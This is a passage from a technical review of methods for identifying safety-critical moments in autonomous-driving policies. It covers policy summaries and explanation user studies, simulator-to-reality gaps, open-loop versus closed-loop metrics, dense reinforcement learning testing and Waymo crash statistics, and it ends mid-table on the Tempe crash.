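The second experiment, with 48 people, added a version called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV that avoids showing several similar clips. When it finds a new moment, it compares it with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps whichever scores higher. When people compared the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart, their odds of choosing correctly were 4.2 times as high as with the basic version. Many participants mentioned that the new summary showed the weakest agent being caught by a ghost, and seeing this failure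 evidently helped them more than another clip of the same skill would have.

People's confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it has left out.

The strongest Pacman agent scored 69% more than the weakest, while the crash rates of the two highway policies differed by only 9%. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that separate summaries of two agents can also look similar even if one agent is much better overall, because both may consider the same states important and act alike in them. An alternative algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for states where two agents would act differently and shows what each does next.

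This could be useful when a manufacturer updates a car's software, because passengers need to know where the new version behaves differently. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) describes a study of a similar task in a small grid world with coloured balls and lava. Participants gave feedback to an agent, then assessed its updated policies by watching demonstrations.

### Working out what a policy prefers

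In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested selected moments in highway-env. They trained four agents with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-hand lane. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritized, or whether it prioritized neither.

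Some participants also saw an explanation called reward decomposition. The agent learns a separate action value $Q_c$ for each type of reward $c$, and chooses the action with the highest sum:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

A bar chart of the parts might show that the agent predicts 6 points from lane changes and only 1 from speed if it moves left.

The study split 127 participants into four groups, which saw moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without the bars. The bars significantly improved participants' answers, but choosing moments with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference. The table shows the share of correct answers about an agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes.

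| Moments shown | Without bars | With bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18% | 44% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 55% |

The bars raised accuracy by 26 to 29 percentage points, while HIGHLIGHTS raised it by 8 to 11, well within the margin of error. The groups with bars did better even though they saw less of the driving, in still images instead of videos.

In a parallel study with 159 people and Pacman agents, HIGHLIGHTS did help people who saw no bars. Septon and colleagues suggest that it failed on the highway because the agents there can't behave very differently from one another. The choice of score may also have contributed. On the highway they used the gap between the best and worst action values, which can be large in almost any traffic, while in Pacman they used the gap between the best and second-best.

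The bars also suited the question unusually well because they show an agent's preferences almost directly. Heat maps have been less successful. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) combined them with HIGHLIGHTS summaries, but Septon and colleagues report that the maps added little because people found them hard to interpret.

Amitai and colleagues used the same task to test their videos of counterfactual actions, which show where the car would have gone if it had taken its second-best action. In their first study, 115 people each saw one type of explanation and rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 7.

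| Shown for each moment | Correct answers | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| The car's own drive only | 31% | 5.40 |
| Counterfactual video | 42% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 5.06 |
| Counterfactual video and reward bars | 64% | 5.29 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone. The group with the fewest correct answers reported the highest satisfaction, though the differences in satisfaction weren't significant. In a second study, 49 people tried all three kinds of explanation. They again did best with the combination, answering 63% correctly, yet 26 of them ranked it last. The counterfactual video alone produced the fewest correct answers, but 28 people ranked it first. A manufacturer that chose explanations by customer satisfaction could easily pick one that leads to fewer correct answers.

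Every group in the first study saw moments selected by the same method, so the table compares ways of explaining moments, not ways of choosing them. Amitai and colleagues repeated the study with moments sampled at random from ordinary driving. All the explanations helped when those moments happened to be informative, but when they weren't, people did worse than chance unless they had both the video and the bars.

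These highway studies provide little evidence about safety. All the agents lost the same 3 points for a crash, and none of the questions was about crashes. A participant who answered every question correctly would know that a car prioritizes speed over being in the right-hand lane, but not whether it would stop in time if the car ahead braked.

### Predicting actions and correcting failures

A more demanding test is to show people a summary of a policy's behaviour and ask them to predict its actions in states outside the summary, so that remembering the examples is not enough. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) used this test in a grid world and a simulation of HIV treatment. An equivalent test for a car would be to show people how it behaves at marked crossings and ask what it will do when someone crosses elsewhere.

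In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) also judged explanations by how well they helped people predict a policy. They selected states that many of the policy's likely paths pass through, such as the doors between rooms in a maze, and report that people understood the policy better as a result. These states work as intermediate goals and needn't be critical. For example, a car may pass the same quiet roundabout on most of its routes, so knowing this would help people predict where the car will go but not whether it will drive safely.

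Recent studies have moved towards written explanations and teams of agents. *From Actions to Words* (2025) compares written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips in a grid world. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people recruited through university mailing lists answered questions about how several agents coordinate their tasks, and did better with the paper's new summaries than with simpler ones. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found eight works that summarise a policy by its critical states, but they define the term differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

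A passenger who takes control also has to know what to do. *ACTER* (2024) generates alternative sequences of actions that would have prevented a failure, much like the successful replays of a crash. Users preferred these sequences to simpler explanations but were no better at diagnosing or correcting failures with them. The paper compares this result with earlier research in which counterfactual explanations gave people false confidence in their predictions.

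### Which judgements improved

To test whether the *selection* of moments helps, researchers must compare selected moments with unselected ones and keep the rest of the explanation the same. The table lists the comparisons that do this.

| Judgement | Study | Effect of selecting moments |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting more trust in the better policy | Huang and colleagues, highway | right direction, not significant |
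| Taking control more often from the worse policy | Huang and colleagues, highway | improved, but fewer takeovers from both policies |
| Choosing the better agent | Amir and Amir, Pacman | improved |
| Identifying an agent's preferences | Septon and colleagues, Pacman | improved without reward bars |
| Identifying an agent's preferences | Septon and colleagues, highway | no significant difference |

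The only significant improvement in a driving task was in takeovers, and it is based on the answers of 20 people who saw critical states. None of these comparisons tested whether seeing selected moments helps people predict what a car will do in a new situation.

Raising people's trust in a policy is easier than making that trust accurate. Mishra, Soni and colleagues report in *Why?* (2022) that their visual tool for questioning an agent promoted trust and understanding better than written explanations did. Higher trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it, so a study of whether trust is accurate has to include a policy that people should distrust, as Huang and colleagues' highway study did.

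### Passengers who hear a wrong explanation

Passengers may also judge a car by the explanations it gives during a ride. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) argues that driving is a good setting for studying errors in these explanations, because people without technical training can evaluate the explanations fairly confidently. For example, if the explanation is that the car stopped for a pedestrian, but the road is empty, anyone can see that it is wrong. The work distinguishes errors about *what* the car is doing from errors about *why*.

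*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman and Kirsh, 2024) tested how errors in a car's explanations affected 232 people in a simulated driving study. The car drove identically whether its explanations were right or wrong, but errors still lowered people's confidence in its driving. They also made people less comfortable relying on the car, more inclined to want control, and less satisfied with the explanations. The effect grew with the severity of the error and the potential harm, so a wrong explanation probably reduces trust more in an emergency than on an empty road.

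Whether this loss of trust is a mistake depends on how the car produces its explanations. If a separate program writes them and has no influence on the driving, a wrong explanation is no reason to doubt the driving, and a passenger who takes control because of it may drive worse than the car would have. But if one model produces both the text and the trajectory, an error can be a useful warning, like the mismatches that Yu and colleagues found in Alpamayo 1.5. Passengers usually can't tell which kind of system they are riding in.

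Wrong explanations could also be common, as they were in Karnik and colleagues' tests of the same model. A passenger who read every explanation might soon lose confidence in a car that drives well. Showing only the explanations that sound right would avoid this, but it would hide the warnings.

People start with different levels of trust. Kaufman and Kirsh found that participants with more prior trust and expertise gave higher ratings. The same explanation could therefore bring a sceptic closer to the right level of trust and push an enthusiast further above it, while an average rating would show only that trust had risen.

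In *Development of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches for Autonomous Vehicles* (Atakishiyev, 2024), a vision-language model explained a car's actions in five recorded traffic scenes. It appeared to answer ordinary questions correctly but gave false explanations in response to misleading questions. Participants judged whether the explanations were correct, then said how safe and comfortable they would feel in a car that gave incorrect ones. They were predicting their feelings, which may differ from how they would act during a ride.

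### Taking control on a screen and in a car

None of these driving studies put participants in a moving car. Most of the people who judged driving policies were Mechanical Turk workers, with average ages between 32 and 39. Amitai and colleagues' participants rated their knowledge of AI as low, so they are reasonable stand-ins for ordinary passengers. Huang and colleagues report their participants' age and sex but not their driving experience, even though their method assumes that viewers know which traffic situations are critical.

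The larger difference is that Huang and colleagues showed people a traffic situation and asked whether they would take control, whereas a driver must first notice that such a situation has begun, which is the hardest part of supervising a car. In the earlier example of a car 30 m behind a slower leader, the driver has 2.4 seconds before only full braking can prevent a crash. In that time, she has to look up, recognise the danger, decide that the car isn't going to respond, and brake, so someone who answers correctly in a survey may still react too late on the road.

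## What driving simulators can and cannot show

Most of the evidence so far, from the value scores to the user studies, comes from simulators. Only a simulator lets an engineer replay the same moment with a different action and cause a crash without hurting anyone.

Simulators also make such replays easy and fast to run. CARLA has a built-in recorder that stores sensor data and control commands for later replay, as Delavari and colleagues describe. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) copy a running simulation at a given state and let a second policy continue driving from there. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws road users as plain boxes and computes about 50,000 vehicle steps a second on one graphics processor. At that speed, XMind's 40 four-second rollouts, with ten vehicles and ten steps a second, would take about a third of a second, although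 a large driving network would slow this down.

A rollout shows what happens in the simulator, but not whether the same moment would be critical on a road. That depends on the difference between the outcomes of the actions, so simulator errors matter much more when they affect some actions more than others. If the simulated engine is slightly too weak, every action loses a little progress and the difference hardly changes. If the simulated brakes are too strong, the outcome of braking improves while the outcome of not braking stays the same, so the difference changes.

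### The last moment to brake

A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2b$, which follows from the earlier formula for the braking a car needs. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped car, and the simulator assumes it can brake at 8 m/s², but the real road allows only 6 m/s², perhaps because it is wet. The car needs 56.25 m to stop in the simulator and 75 m on the real road, so the last moment at which braking avoids the crash comes 18.75 m, or 0.625 seconds, earlier on the real road.

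A search through simulated rollouts would mark the state 56.25 m from the stopped car as safety-critical. On the real road, a car that starts to brake there still hits the stopped car at 15 m/s. To avoid the crash, it would have to start braking at 75 m, where waiting does no harm in the simulator.

If the policy decides once a second, as in highway-env, this error makes the search mark a different decision in about five cases out of eight. If the policy decides every tenth of a second, the mark is six or seven decisions too late.

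Wrong friction can also reverse the order of two moments, because the timing error grows with speed:

$$\Delta t = \frac{v}{2}\left(\frac{1}{b_{\text{real}}} - \frac{1}{b_{\text{sim}}}\right)$$

The table shows how much time each of two cars has left before it must brake fully.

| Situation | Brakes at 8 m/s² | Brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s, 90 m from a stopped car | 1.1 s | 0.5 s |
| 10 m/s, 15 m from a stopped car | 0.9 s | 0.7 s |

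The slower car looks more urgent when the brakes are strong, and the faster car does when they are weak. CARLA models wheel friction and suspension, but someone has to choose the values. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds later than the simulated ones, the last moment to brake in time comes 0.2 seconds earlier at any speed.

### One track, simulated and real

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) measured how often simulated and physical tests agree. They used a 1:16-scale electric car on an 11 m track, and a simulated copy of both. Three neural networks steered the car at about walking pace, with no traffic. Stocco and colleagues trained each network separately for the simulated and physical cars, on 30 laps of manual driving, so they compared policies of the same design rather than one policy in both settings.

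In ordinary conditions, all six trained networks drove 50 laps without leaving the track. Their steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the physical car, but the car's position on the track differed for all three network designs. The physical car corrected its course more often and more sharply, which Stocco and colleagues suspect was due to noisier images and the delay between a command and the mechanical response. If they had compared only the steering commands, they would have wrongly concluded that the networks drive the same way in both settings.

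They then disturbed the camera images in 642 one-lap runs, which formed 321 pairs. Most pairs had a fault such as blur, fog or low resolution, and the rest had a pattern designed to mislead the network. They scored each run on whether the car left the track, in which section, and whether it recovered.

| Disturbance | Pairs | Same score | Worse in simulation | Worse on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
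| Image faults | 285 | 165 | 44 | 76 |
| Misleading patterns | 36 | 20 | 16 | 0 |

The scores matched in 58% of pairs. Comparing only the overall success rates would have missed most of this disagreement. With image faults, the simulated car completed 88 of 285 laps without leaving the track, and the physical car completed 79.

The gap also depended on the kind of fault. When brightness, contrast or saturation changed, the simulated car completed 18 of 45 laps and the physical car completed 7. With reduced resolution, the physical car did slightly better, completing 35 laps to the simulated car's 30. A search for critical moments in this simulator would therefore probably underestimate the danger of changes in light.

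Some of the mismatches may be due to chance, because each test ran only once in each world. Tests of a model car at 1.4 m/s also provide little evidence about emergency braking on a motorway.

### Camera images

A policy can behave very differently when its input images change. *PCLA-Bridge* (2026) presents software that connects policies trained in the CARLA simulator to other simulators and to recordings. It reports that these policies barely pressed the throttle when given real camera images. Any score computed from such a policy's outputs would be just as unreliable on real images, even if it had been accurate in CARLA.

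Neural reconstruction simulators are designed to close this gap by building a three-dimensional scene from recordings of a real drive and rendering it from new viewpoints. 3D Gaussian splatting, a common technique, represents the scene as many soft coloured blobs. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave three policies both the original images and the reconstructed ones. The policies' errors in predicting the human driver's path were nearly the same on both sets of images.

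The simulated images are reliable only near the path of the original drive. Lin and colleagues cut off simulated drives that stray too far from it, because the rendering starts to show artefacts. This seriously limits the search for critical states. Swerving around an obstacle takes the car away from the recorded path, so the images are least reliable for some of the actions that an engineer most needs to compare.

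A failure in such a simulator can still reveal a real fault. *AutoE2E* (2026) trained a driving model on recordings, then let it drive in five reconstructed scenes. The model hit nothing, but it left the road in four scenes within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds of taking control. The paper traced this to one of the model's inputs, the car's own recent turning rate, which tended to make the model continue any turn it had begun. With this input set to zero in a replay, the planned path stayed within about 2° of straight, even where the live car had drifted 5° to 10° off its lane. The paper had not yet let the car drive without this input, so the remedy is untested.

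Recordings would not have exposed this fault, because the human driver in them keeps the car in its lane whatever the model predicts. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also reports a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results in photorealistic simulators, so better images alone don't remove that gap.

In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes of the performance gap. They trained a converter that adjusts a policy's internal image features to a new simulator, and this recovered much of the performance lost to unfamiliar images. They argue that most of the remaining gap comes from training a policy to match a recorded path instead of rewarding it for what happens when it drives.

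Rowe and colleagues trained a driving policy in Gigapixel's simulated world of boxes, then adapted only its image processing to real images. In a reconstruction simulator called HUGSIM, the policy completed 50.1% of its routes on average, compared with 49.8% for a similar policy trained on human driving. A simulator can apparently teach useful driving decisions without realistic images, although this test was also done in simulation.

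### Other drivers who don't react

Many simulators replay recorded traffic, so the other vehicles repeat their original movements whatever the simulated car does. Others control those vehicles with a simple rule. A common one, the intelligent driver model, sets each vehicle's acceleration from its own speed, its gap to the vehicle in front and that vehicle's speed.

The choice can determine whether a lane change looks fatal or harmless, for example when a car moves into a lane 10 m ahead of a vehicle travelling 5 m/s faster.

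| What the vehicle behind does | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeats its recorded speed | crash after 2 seconds |
| Brakes at once, as a simple rule might | 1.25 m/s² is enough |
| Brakes after 1 second | 2.5 m/s² is enough |
| Looks away for 2 seconds | crash |

A search would mark this lane change as a fatal mistake if the simulator replays recorded traffic, but would mark nothing if the simulated drivers follow a rule to always react at once. On a real road, the risk depends on how many drivers look away. Recorded traffic can also hide a danger. If the vehicle behind slowed down to let the human driver in, it will slow down again in the replay, even for a policy that cuts in without warning. The same doubt applies to the repairs in Guan and Li's nuPlan tests.

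Zhao and colleagues tested three policies, with and without their own corrections, first among vehicles that followed the intelligent driver model and then among vehicles designed to cause trouble. All six versions scored about 4 to 13 points lower out of 100 among the second group of vehicles, but their ranking stayed the same, which is reassuring for anyone who only wants to choose the best policy.

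Testing only in rule-following traffic may hide some critical moments. The best uncorrected policy lost 2.3 points for at-fault collisions in the rule-following traffic and 5.0 points in the hostile traffic. The additional collisions probably happened in situations that had looked harmless when everybody else followed the rule.

### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

Closed-loop simulation is slow, so developers often rely on open-loop scores. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a popular compromise. The policy plans a path for the next four seconds, and the software checks that path for collisions, progress and other qualities while the recorded traffic continues unchanged.

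*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores for eight policies that have both. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test on 220 short CARLA routes where other vehicles react. The table shows how well each open-loop measure predicts the order of the closed-loop scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

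| Open-loop measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Progress | 0.83 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.45 |
| Overall NAVSIM score | 0.90 |

An older measure, the average distance from the human driver's path, had no significant relationship with closed-loop scores in a separate comparison of seven policies.

The overall result looks good, but the evidence is weaker for the collision measure, which is the one most closely related to safety. With only eight policies, the 95% interval for its correlation with the closed-loop score runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the measure may be a useless predictor or an excellent one. The policies also scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, which makes them hard to tell apart. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that an open-loop test predicts crashes, because the closed-loop score combines collisions with route completion and traffic violations.

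SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight policies but ranked fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this ranking to penalties for driving too slowly, but that is doubtful because they also state that the closed-loop scoring method used for these policies reports slow driving separately.

A four-second check misses decisions whose consequences take longer to appear. Zhao and colleagues found that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulated drive was longer than the policy's planned path. A policy that drifts slightly to one side may pass every short check but later leave the road.

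Even closed-loop results can depend on how often the model replans. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) compared a model trained on recordings with one trained in reactive simulation, over six-second drives at a junction. With the least frequent replanning, their collision rates were similar, at 1.28% for the model trained on recordings and 1.43% for the other. With the most frequent replanning, the rates rose to 10.00% and 4.56%. Testing only with the least frequent replanning would have missed this difference. Each new plan starts from wherever the previous one left the car, so frequent replanning gives errors more chances to build up.

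### Traffic predicted by a neural network

A world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will continue after an action. In principle, it could replace both recorded traffic and simple rules, because it learns from recordings how people respond to one another. To do so, it would have to predict correctly what happens when the car acts differently than it did in the recordings.

*Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this ability in three models that predict traffic. Each model first controlled every vehicle, including the test car. Then the test car repeated its recorded path while the model controlled the others.

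In one example, the recorded car stopped at a junction when the light turned yellow. When the model controlled all the traffic, the car drove through and another vehicle followed. When the car instead stopped as it had in reality, the vehicle behind didn't react and ran into it. A search for critical moments in this simulator could mark stopping at a yellow light as a deadly error, and a policy trained there might learn not to stop.

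The table gives each model's realism score (higher is better) and the share of scenarios in which the simulation became clearly less realistic once the model lost control of the car.

| Model | Realism | Clearly less realistic |
|---|---|---|
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.662 | 16.7% |
| GUMP | 0.702 | 35.6% |
| SMART | 0.746 | 0.6% |

GUMP scored higher than TrafficBots on the usual measure of realism but failed twice as often in this test. Schofield and colleagues attribute SMART's result to its training on recorded movements, which kept it from learning to rely on controlling all the traffic. When they made some vehicles follow their recorded movements during TrafficBots' training too, its failure rate fell from 16.7% to 7.2%, with almost no loss of realism.

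SMART's 0.6% is still weak evidence that it can predict the effects of actions the human driver didn't take. The test car always repeated what the driver had done, so the recording showed how the surrounding traffic should respond. To rank the choices at a junction, a model must also predict what the vehicle behind would have done if the car had accelerated or swerved, which no recording shows because the driver did neither.

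### Which scenarios the simulator contains

Simulator tests can reveal safety-critical states only in the kinds of situations that someone has built into the simulator. If it has no cyclists, the tests will find no critical states involving cyclists, however accurately it models braking and renders images.

The mix of situations also matters when a method marks a fixed share of states, such as the top 10%. Suppose dangerous cut-ins always score highest and make up 5% of the states in one set of drives. The method marks all of them, along with an equal number of other states, such as late merges. If cut-ins make up 20% of the states in a second set, the method marks only half of them and none of the merges, although the policy hasn't changed.

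Realistic traffic is also hard to simulate. About 30% of the practitioners surveyed in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) named a lack of dynamic simulation as a concern.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Simulated testing is still useful despite these gaps, and one of its best results comes from concentrating on critical moments. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the *surrounding* vehicles to challenge an automated car. Ordinary traffic rarely does this, so nearly all of an ordinary simulated drive is uninformative.

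One method removes the states that aren't safety-critical from the training data and learns from the rest. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, describes this as cutting out the long stretches when everyone behaves as expected and keeping the moments that demand action, such as when another driver runs a red light.

A simplified calculation shows why this helps. A common form of reinforcement learning changes the policy in proportion to

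$$\sum_t G\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t),$$

where $G$ is the result of the whole episode and $\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)$ is the change that makes action $a_t$ more likely. Every action in an episode that ends in a crash gets the same credit, whether it contributed or not. For actions that made no difference, the credit averages out to zero over many episodes, but in the meantime it adds random noise. If one step in 1,000 matters and every step adds the same amount of independent noise, removing the other 999 cuts the variance by a factor of 1,000. The algorithm then needs roughly a thousandth of the episodes to learn equally well.

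Feng and colleagues report that the resulting traffic makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. With that speed-up, a tester who would otherwise need almost 400,000 ordinary runs to expect one crash would need only 4 to 400.

Another test of the method used a real car, which ran the driving software Autoware on a motorway test track and an urban one. Augmented reality supplied the surrounding traffic, so a crash with another vehicle harmed nobody. The car's tyres, brakes and delays were real, which removes the problem of simulated friction, at least on those surfaces. How far such a test checks the cameras depends on whether the augmented-reality software inserts the virtual vehicles into the camera images or passes their positions directly to the car.

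The other drivers remain a model, however. Traffic that misbehaves more often than real people do will cause too many crashes, so a tester needs to correct the count. The standard correction gives each crash a weight:

$$\text{crash rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if test $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $p_i$ is the probability that human drivers would behave as the other vehicles did, and $q_i$ is the probability of that behavior in the test traffic. If human drivers cut in dangerously once in 10,000 encounters and the test vehicles do so once in 10, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

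The estimate is therefore only as accurate as $p_i$. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true rate of such crashes is twice the estimate, however many tests the engineer runs. If the model includes no drivers who go the wrong way down a slip road, the estimate leaves out the crashes they would cause. CCAT, a research centre that helped fund Mcity's simulations, reports on its page *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* that the traffic data behind them come from junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit. Drivers elsewhere may behave differently, and so may drivers who notice that the car beside them is automated.

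The method also depends on removing only states that do not affect the outcome, because the surrounding vehicles never learn to exploit a removed state. The search concentrates on what other road users do, so it is poorly suited to finding mistakes that a car makes alone, such as the drift off the road in *AutoE2E*.

### How to strengthen a simulated claim

The simplest check is to repeat the search under different assumptions. An engineer could set the maximum braking to 6, 7 and 8 m/s², set the brake delay to zero and 0.2 seconds, and have the other drivers repeat their recorded movements, follow a rule, or react a second late. Combining these settings gives 18 versions of every drive. XMind's four traffic conditions are a limited version of this check.

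She should then compare events rather than single time steps. A change in friction moves the last moment to brake by about half a second, but both marks still refer to the same event, the lead car braking. A correlation across the whole drive would also mislead, because most moments are uneventful and their order is meaningless. If 30 events are marked with the original settings and 24 of them are still marked in all 18 versions, those 24 deserve more confidence, and the other six show which assumption needs measuring.

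Another check is to run the same policy in a different simulator, which *PCLA-Bridge* makes easier. If a critical moment disappears in the new simulator, the physics or images of one of the two probably caused the difference. No policy performed best in all the simulators that *PCLA-Bridge* connects, so results from one need to be checked in another. Agreement between two simulators is weaker evidence if both use the same rule to control other drivers.

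Physical tests are expensive, but a simulator can help choose which ones to run. Stocco and colleagues looked at 86 disturbed runs that the simulated car had completed, and the physical car failed in 25 of them. They then selected the 42 runs in which the network had been unusually uncertain in simulation. These contained 21 of the 25 failures, whereas 42 runs chosen at random would have contained about 12. The selection missed four failures, which Stocco and colleagues report as 5% of all 86 runs, but which is 16% of the failures.

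Engineers can also use pairs of real and simulated tests to correct a simulator's bias. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of learning robots, describes one such method, SureSim, with examples from robot arms. In the simplest version, the engineer calculates the average difference between the paired results (real minus simulated) and adds it to the simulated average.

Suppose a car fails in 2% of 10,000 simulated emergency stops. An engineer repeats 200 of those stops on a test track, and the real car fails in 10 of them, while the simulated car failed in 6. Adding the difference, 4/200 or 2%, to the simulator's 2% gives a corrected failure rate of 4%. If four of the stops failed in both, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 7%, which is wide but, unlike the simulator's 2%, accounts for the simulator's error. For failures that happen once in a million stops, 200 pairs would almost certainly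 contain none, and the correction would be zero however wrong the simulator was.

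## Evidence from public roads

Driving on public roads involves real tyres, cameras and other drivers, but nobody can replay a moment there with a different action. Crash counts show how often deployed self-driving cars crash compared with human drivers, and investigations of individual crashes show which decisions led to each one.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

Traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a driverless car has a true rate of $\lambda$ deaths per mile. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To claim with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than the human one, a tester needs enough miles without a death to push that chance down to 5%:

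$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} = \frac{3.00}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}$$

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. A single death raises the distance required to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that showing a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, but objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are very few crashes.

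Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in the formula, but it doesn't establish how Waymo's rate of fatal crashes compares with the national rate. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate category, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on them. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

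The formula also holds only if the driver stays the same, but Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. Strictly speaking, a developer who replaces the driving network would have to start counting again.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles of driving. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that companies must file under a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also raises the human figure to allow for the 32% that people never report. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, most recently for 56.7 million miles,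 but Waymo did the analysis itself.

In a separate analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body independent of Waymo, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026, *Rise of the machines*) read the crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, because companies had to report even slight contact. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a third comparison, which used insurance claims.

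| Analysis | Driverless miles | What it counts | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | crashes with any injury | 82% fewer |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer |
| IIHS | about 50 million | crashes worth reporting to the police | 68% fewer |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | about 25 million | claims for bodily injury | 92% fewer |

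The 95% figure means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the human benchmark is right, the reduction is at least 85%, even allowing for chance in so small a count. But Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports, and a crash stays "unknown" if Waymo can't obtain the report in time.

Smart Cities Dive reports that the IIHS result is based on 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Allowing for chance alone, the reduction could be between about 60% and 76%. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes and different years. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, which probably makes Waymo look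 worse if its cars drive mostly in the densest districts.

Driverless cars may have fewer injuries partly because they are often empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference in injuries, because Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which any airbag opened, and its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

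All of these figures measure a whole service, including its sensors, route planning and remote staff, rather than the driving policy alone. They apply only to Waymo, since no other operator publishes enough mileage.

### Which crashes remain

An average reduction of 82% conceals large differences between situations. The table shows some of Waymo's counts of injury crashes.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
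|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the roughly 183 injury crashes that remain, and in most of them another driver hit the robotaxi. Jang compared rear-end crashes above a certain severity across all US operators, and found that the automated car was hit about eight times as often as it hit another vehicle. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

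A car that brakes for no reason can cause another driver to hit it from behind, so the car's own decision may matter even when it is the one hit. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40% less often than into each other. Waymo's cars therefore don't seem to provoke more of these crashes overall than human drivers do, though needless braking may have caused some of them.

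One crash shows that the decisive moment can come well before the impact. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes how a routing error in October 2025 sent a Waymo onto a freeway, where it wasn't qualified to drive. It stopped in the right-hand lane, and four vehicles got past safely. After two minutes and 18 seconds, a car steering around the Waymo hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

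Five seconds before the crash, the robotaxi was already parked and had no good options, so a search that restarts the drive there would miss the mistake, which was the turn onto the freeway. If neither vehicle touched the Waymo, the company's comparison also leaves out the crash, because it counts only crashes with contact, as police databases do.

### Tempe, second by second

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, can reconstruct a single crash in much more detail. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was walking a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car with a human operator behind the wheel hit her.

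The car's data and a video of the operator give this sequence:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
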